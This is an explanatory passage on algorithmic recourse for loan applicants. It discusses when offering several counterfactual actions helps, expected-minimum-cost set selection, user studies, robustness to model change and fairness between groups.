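Suppose each action is possible for a given applicant with probability 0.4. If the list has three versions of one action, either all of them are possible or none are, so the chance that the applicant can use at least one is still 0.4. If the list has three different actions and the obstacles to them are independent, the chance that all three are impossible is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the chance that the applicant can use at least one is 0.784.

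The gain from offering several actions depends mostly on whether the actions are independent. If three independent actions are each possible for an applicant with probability 0.4, the chance that at least one is possible is 0.784. Suppose instead that all three take money, half of all applicants have enough, and each action is independently possible for those applicants with probability 0.8. Each action still has an overall probability of 0.4, but the chance that at least one is possible drops to 0.496. If lack of money is the only obstacle, offering three actions helps no more people than offering one.

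| List | Chance that at least one action works |
|---|---|
| Three versions of one action | 0.4 |
| Three different actions, independent obstacles | 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 |
| Three different actions, all needing money and something else | 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.496 |
| Three different actions, all needing only money | 0.4 |
| Three different but harder actions (0.15 each), independent obstacles | 1 − 0.85³ = 0.386 |

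In the last row, three options that few people can manage help slightly less than one decent option. Methods that get variety by making bigger changes risk this result.

Counting the different feature sets in a list doesn't show whether its actions share an obstacle. Saving more, paying off a debt and shortening a loan change three different features, but all three take spare cash every month. A list can suit more people when its actions have obstacles that affect different people. If one action needs money and another needs free time, and people who lack one tend to have the other, two actions that each suit 40% of applicants could together suit up to 80%, compared with 64% if the obstacles were independent. A lender compiling a short list should therefore consider who could not follow each action, and look for another that those people could.

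### Choosing a set for unknown costs

Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, turn this idea into an objective. They give each person a cost function, which prices any change to any feature between 0 (no effort) and 1 (as hard as possible), or at infinity if the person can't or won't make it. The cost of an action is the sum over its features. The lender doesn't know anyone's cost function, so it samples M plausible ones, C₁ to C_M, and looks for the set S of approved records that minimises

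EMC(S) = (1/M) Σᵢ min over s in S of Cost(x, s; Cᵢ)

EMC stands for expected minimum cost. The minimum is there because a person needs only one good option and will ignore the others.

Take four of the actions from the loan example, and three sampled people with invented costs:

| | A: shorten the loan | B: save 5 more | D: earn 11 more | E: earn 31 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
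| Person 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Person 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

A lender that can show only one action should show D, which is tolerable for everyone. Adding E to D gains nothing, because everyone finds E harder than D. Adding A or B to D gives an expected minimum cost of 0.33, but the best pair is A and B, at (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.27. The lender therefore has to choose the options together, because the best single action may not belong in the best set.

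This objective has no term for diversity. It rewards a difference between actions only when some sampled person would benefit, so it doesn't reward needless changes. It would also keep both mixtures of income and savings if some people preferred each, which counting feature sets can't do.

To sample a cost function, Yadav and colleagues randomly pick which of the changeable features the person is willing to change and draw a preference score for each of these. The cost of a change depends partly on the number of steps and partly on the percentiles crossed, and it is lower for preferred features. Their search method, COLS, alters two features of a record at a time and swaps the new record into the set whenever this lowers the expected minimum cost. P-COLS runs several of these searches in parallel and keeps the best result.

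They tested sets of ten on simulated users whose costs the search had not seen. A user counted as satisfied if the cheapest option cost less than 1. The results below are for the Adult data:

| Method | Users satisfied | Users with any possible option | Diversity score | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-COLS | 75.8% | 79.2% | 25.6 | 22% |
| COLS | 72.6% | 76.1% | 25.8 | 24% |
| Ustun and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 56.9% | 18.4 | 26% |
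| Random search | 6.3% | 31.8% | 48.3 | 60% |
| DiCE | 2.5% | 8.3% | 3.9 | 53% |

In a separate test, a search that maximised diversity satisfied 0.0% of users. Yadav and colleagues conclude that diversity may not be necessary for satisfaction and that lenders should optimise expected cost instead.

The advice is sound, but the results are weaker evidence against offering different actions than they seem. The diversity score is the average distance between counterfactuals, so it rises when they make large changes to many features. The search that maximised this score changed 64% of the features in an average record, and an action fails if the person refuses even one of its changes. Someone who independently accepts each change with probability one half would accept all the changes in an eight-change action only one time in 256. DiCE also changed many features, but its diversity score was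 the lowest of the five methods, so too much variety can't explain its failure. Among the three methods that changed about a quarter of the features, the two that satisfied more users also had more diverse sets.

The standard for "satisfied" is also low. No single-feature change that a person is willing to make can cost more than 1, so nearly all such changes meet it. For example, one simulated woman who works 32 hours a week could get a favourable prediction by working 70, at a cost of 0.695, and she would count as satisfied. Like the probabilities above, the measure mostly reflects whether the list contains an action that changes only features the person is willing to change.

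The sampler also picks acceptable features at random, so the simulation has no obstacles that affect several features at once, such as a shortage of money that makes savings, debt and loan term all hard to change. A lender could fix this by sampling people with such obstacles. Yadav and colleagues did test some wrong assumptions about costs, and satisfaction fell by only about 3 percentage points when users' acceptable features were unlike those in the sample. But these users were still simulated with the same general method, and nobody has shown that it describes real applicants. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked such cost functions, either by computer or with people.

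Yadav and colleagues told three undergraduate research assistants with a background in computer science the preferences of 100 simulated users and asked them to play the part of those users. By majority vote, the assistants preferred COLS's recommendations in 57% of cases and those of Ustun and colleagues' method in 25%. This suggests that the cost formula matches how people interpret the stated preferences, but the study didn't test what applicants would do with their own lists of recommendations.

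### Experiments with one, two and several counterfactuals

In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) ran a laboratory study with 112 participants and a loan scenario. They compared showing one counterfactual with showing several, and tested an interface for comparing the examples. Participants who saw several counterfactuals scored higher on objective understanding and satisfaction than those who saw one. Answers to open questions suggested that the comparison features also helped understanding.

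That is good evidence for using several examples to explain a decision. Research on teaching also supports this. Laugel and colleagues cite work with medical students in which a single analogy for a complex concept carried a high risk of misconceptions, while several well-chosen ones helped. But a person can understand a decision better and still pick a poor way to change it. Several versions of one action might also improve understanding by showing more of the model's threshold, but they wouldn't give the person anything new to do.

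Upadhyay and colleagues measured people's choices directly. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants could recommend up to four courses over three semesters. If the student got in, they earned a bonus of up to 10 cents, which was larger for faster plans. Speed mattered because the students were struggling to pay rent, but the model that judged the applications did not take the timetable into account.

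One experiment compared a single counterfactual with "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. A later experiment compared two counterfactuals with reason codes. The researchers analysed 100 participants in the first and 102 in the second, and every participant saw both kinds of explanation. In some cases, the timetable let a student complete the recommended courses in two semesters. In others, following the recommendation took three semesters, although another successful plan took only two. The experiment with two counterfactuals also included cases where only one of them took three semesters.

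| Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, no delay | Semesters, one option slow | Semesters, recommendation slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | | 2.90 |
| Reason codes, same experiment | 77.2% | 2.08 | | 2.47 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes, same experiment | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 |

(For two counterfactuals, the last column covers cases where both were slow. The semesters are averages over accepted applications.)

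Seeing a second counterfactual seems to have helped people get accepted. People did no better with one counterfactual than with reason codes, but they did almost 16 percentage points better with two. The comparison between one and two is indirect, because no participant saw one counterfactual in some tasks and two in others, and the two experiments used different timetables.

People also chose sensibly when the options differed in speed, which was the difference that mattered. With one slow option and one fast one, successful plans averaged 2.13 semesters, so only about one in eight took three. This is the best evidence for the premise that people can choose for themselves.

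The second option did not help when both options met the same obstacle. Nearly every successful plan from participants shown two options took three semesters, while participants given reason codes often found the faster plan. One participant wrongly explained that "no matter what Harper would be risking coming close to being evicted". This participant had apparently taken the two options for a complete list and stopped searching. Telling people that other routes exist, or showing the most important features alongside the options, might prevent this, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not test such a combination.

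They regard the case where every recommendation is slow as the more realistic one, since no algorithm has information about all of a person's circumstances. That assumption is fair for a single counterfactual, but whether it is fair for a set depends on how the lender chose the options. If each option has a 60% chance of meeting an obstacle, two options will both meet one 36% of the time if their obstacles are independent, but 60% of the time if they share the same obstacle.

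Participants' preferences did not reliably match their results. About three-quarters preferred the counterfactuals to reason codes in each experiment, even the one where a single counterfactual led to no more acceptances and to slower plans when it conflicted with the timetable. Satisfaction scores therefore can't show which kind of list is better. Experiments in which people advise fictional students for a few cents also can't fully predict what they would do about their own debts.

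Neither study compared kinds of diversity. Bove and colleagues varied the number of counterfactuals, and Upadhyay and colleagues chose their second counterfactual to fit the timetable. Laugel and colleagues left a comparison to future work, and there still seems to be no published experiment that compares the success of people given three versions of one action with that of people given three different actions of similar difficulty. The claim that different actions help more than different values is therefore based on the argument and the arithmetic.

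### Long lists, disclosure and gaming

Bove and colleagues built an interface for comparing counterfactuals because they worried that seeing several might confuse people who know little about machine learning or lending. The number of options is the easiest source of confusion to control, since the benefit of each extra option shrinks quickly. If each action independently has a 0.4 chance of success, adding a second raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 0.24, a fourth by 0.086 and a tenth by 0.004. Yadav and colleagues varied the size of the set from 1 to 30 and similarly found that three to ten options were usually enough to come close to the best result.

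Short lists also reveal less of the model, but sometimes two options are enough to reveal all of it. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 40. An applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 1 learns that they could qualify by earning 18 more or saving 9 more. Since 18 more income has the same effect as 9 more savings, savings must count double. The first option then gives the threshold, which is 38 + 2 × 1 = 40. Anyone who guesses that the rule is linear now knows all of it. The options "earn 18 more" and "earn 25 more" would have revealed far less. In general, reconstructing a linear rule with d features takes d suitable records on its threshold, and applicants can pool the records they have.

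The variety that makes a list useful also lets outsiders learn more from it. Upadhyay and colleagues limited their lists to two counterfactuals for this reason. Rounding the amounts up would hide the exact threshold, but the recommended changes would then be slightly larger than applicants need.

A separate problem is gaming, which Upadhyay and colleagues describe as finding superficial improvements that win approval without improving what the lender cares about. For example, an applicant could borrow from a relative to raise their savings, but couldn't fake accepting a longer loan term. Because applicants choose the easiest option, including the easiest to fake, one easily faked option makes the whole list easy to game. But if a cosmetic change can win approval, the fault lies in the model, and hiding the option only keeps it from honest applicants.

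### Options that fail when the model changes

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) warn in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* that retraining a model can invalidate advice people have already received. The easiest actions are the most vulnerable because they end right at the decision threshold. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) found that counterfactuals close to real data stayed valid more often when the model changed than those requiring the least effort, but were harder to achieve. They proved that, under ideal conditions, staying close to real data at most doubles the effort required.

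Offering several options doesn't remove the risk that retraining the model will invalidate a recommendation. Suppose each recommendation stays valid after retraining with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The one that the applicant carries out works with probability 0.8, however long the list is. The chance that all the recommendations on a list of three stay valid is only 51%, so a lender that offers more options is more likely to have given someone bad advice. A second option is useful as a fallback after another refusal, provided the applicant is able to act twice. The lender would protect people better by promising to honour its recommendations for a fixed period.

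The same difficulty can arise without retraining. Several models may be equally accurate overall but give different decisions for one applicant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) looks for one action that would get the applicant approved by all of them. The method works like a game with hundreds of rounds. In each round, one player proposes an action that is not too hard for the applicant, and the other puts more weight on the models that score that action lowest.

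How often such an action exists depends on how much effort a person can make. With 24 linear models trained on German Credit and a small budget for changes, Jabbari found:

| What the refused applicant needs | Share who can achieve it |
|---|---|
| An action that satisfies one model (average over the 24) | 92.5% |
| A separate action for each of the 24 models | 64.4% |
| One action that satisfies all 24 models | 57.2% |

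For about 7% of applicants, every model could be satisfied by some action within the effort budget, but no single action within it satisfied them all. A list could include a different action for each model, but applicants would have to guess which one to take because they must act before knowing which model the lender will use. Allowing more effort helped much more than adding options would. With a budget two and a half times as large, Jabbari's method satisfied all 24 models for 99.7% of applicants.

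A sensible set might pair an easy action that works under the current model with a harder one that would work under most plausible models. Both could change the same features in the same direction, so they would count as one piece of advice under the tests used for loan terms and incomes. But an applicant who can't risk a second refusal might choose the harder action because it is safer, if the lender explains the difference.

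Diversity does help with another kind of instability, in which a tiny difference between two applicants leads to completely different advice. With a typical spread of 10 for both income and loan term, the applicant who earns 20 is 1.1 away from earning 31 and 1.2 away from the shorter loan. Of these two options, earning more is nearer. A neighbour who earns 18 has to earn 13 more, a distance of 1.3, so the shorter loan is nearer. If both applicants see both options, they get almost the same advice. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2024) shows that returning several counterfactuals can guarantee this kind of stability where returning one can't. The guarantee may require far too many counterfactuals, so the paper's practical method uses a diversity criterion to select a manageable number, without the full guarantee.

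### Whether groups get an equal choice

Treating similar people alike is also a matter of fairness. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, imagine two applicants with similar finances. One learns that a higher salary would be enough, while the other hears only about finding a co-signer and improving a credit score. The researchers want similar individuals to receive similar counterfactuals and groups to have "equal choice of recourse", meaning that people in each group have a similar number of valid options. They train a system by reinforcement learning, rewarding both kinds of fairness as well as the usual qualities, such as closeness. They report that on three datasets the system achieved both kinds of fairness while keeping the counterfactuals close and plausible.

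Two groups can have the same number of valid options but different chances of being able to use one. Suppose one group's options are a shorter loan, a longer loan and more savings, while the other's are three different pay rises. Each option is possible with probability 0.4. If the obstacles to the first group's options are independent, a typical member has a 0.784 chance of being able to use at least one. If the pay rises are either all possible or all impossible, a member of the second group has only a 0.4 chance. Counting the distinct patterns of which features increase or decrease, after removing needless changes, would show this difference. It wouldn't show when a group's options all fail for lack of money, which is most likely in poorer groups.

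Simulated users can hide the same problem. Yadav and colleagues drew the costs for women and men from the same distribution, so their tests can't show whether one group would find the actions harder. P-COLS satisfied 76.5% of the women and 76.8% of the men, which shows only that it worked about equally well on the two groups' records.

Disagreement between models adds to the inequality. Jabbari measured how often people in different groups could find an action within a set limit on effort. The gap between groups was generally wider when the action had to satisfy 24 models than the average gap for one model. Allowing more effort didn't reliably narrow it. When the limit doubled, the gap between borrowers under 40 and those aged 40 or over in Give Me Some Credit fell from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points, but the gap between women and men in COMPAS rose from 7.0 to 16.5. These figures are often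 highly uncertain, but a lender can't assume that advice which works for more people overall will also work more equally across groups.
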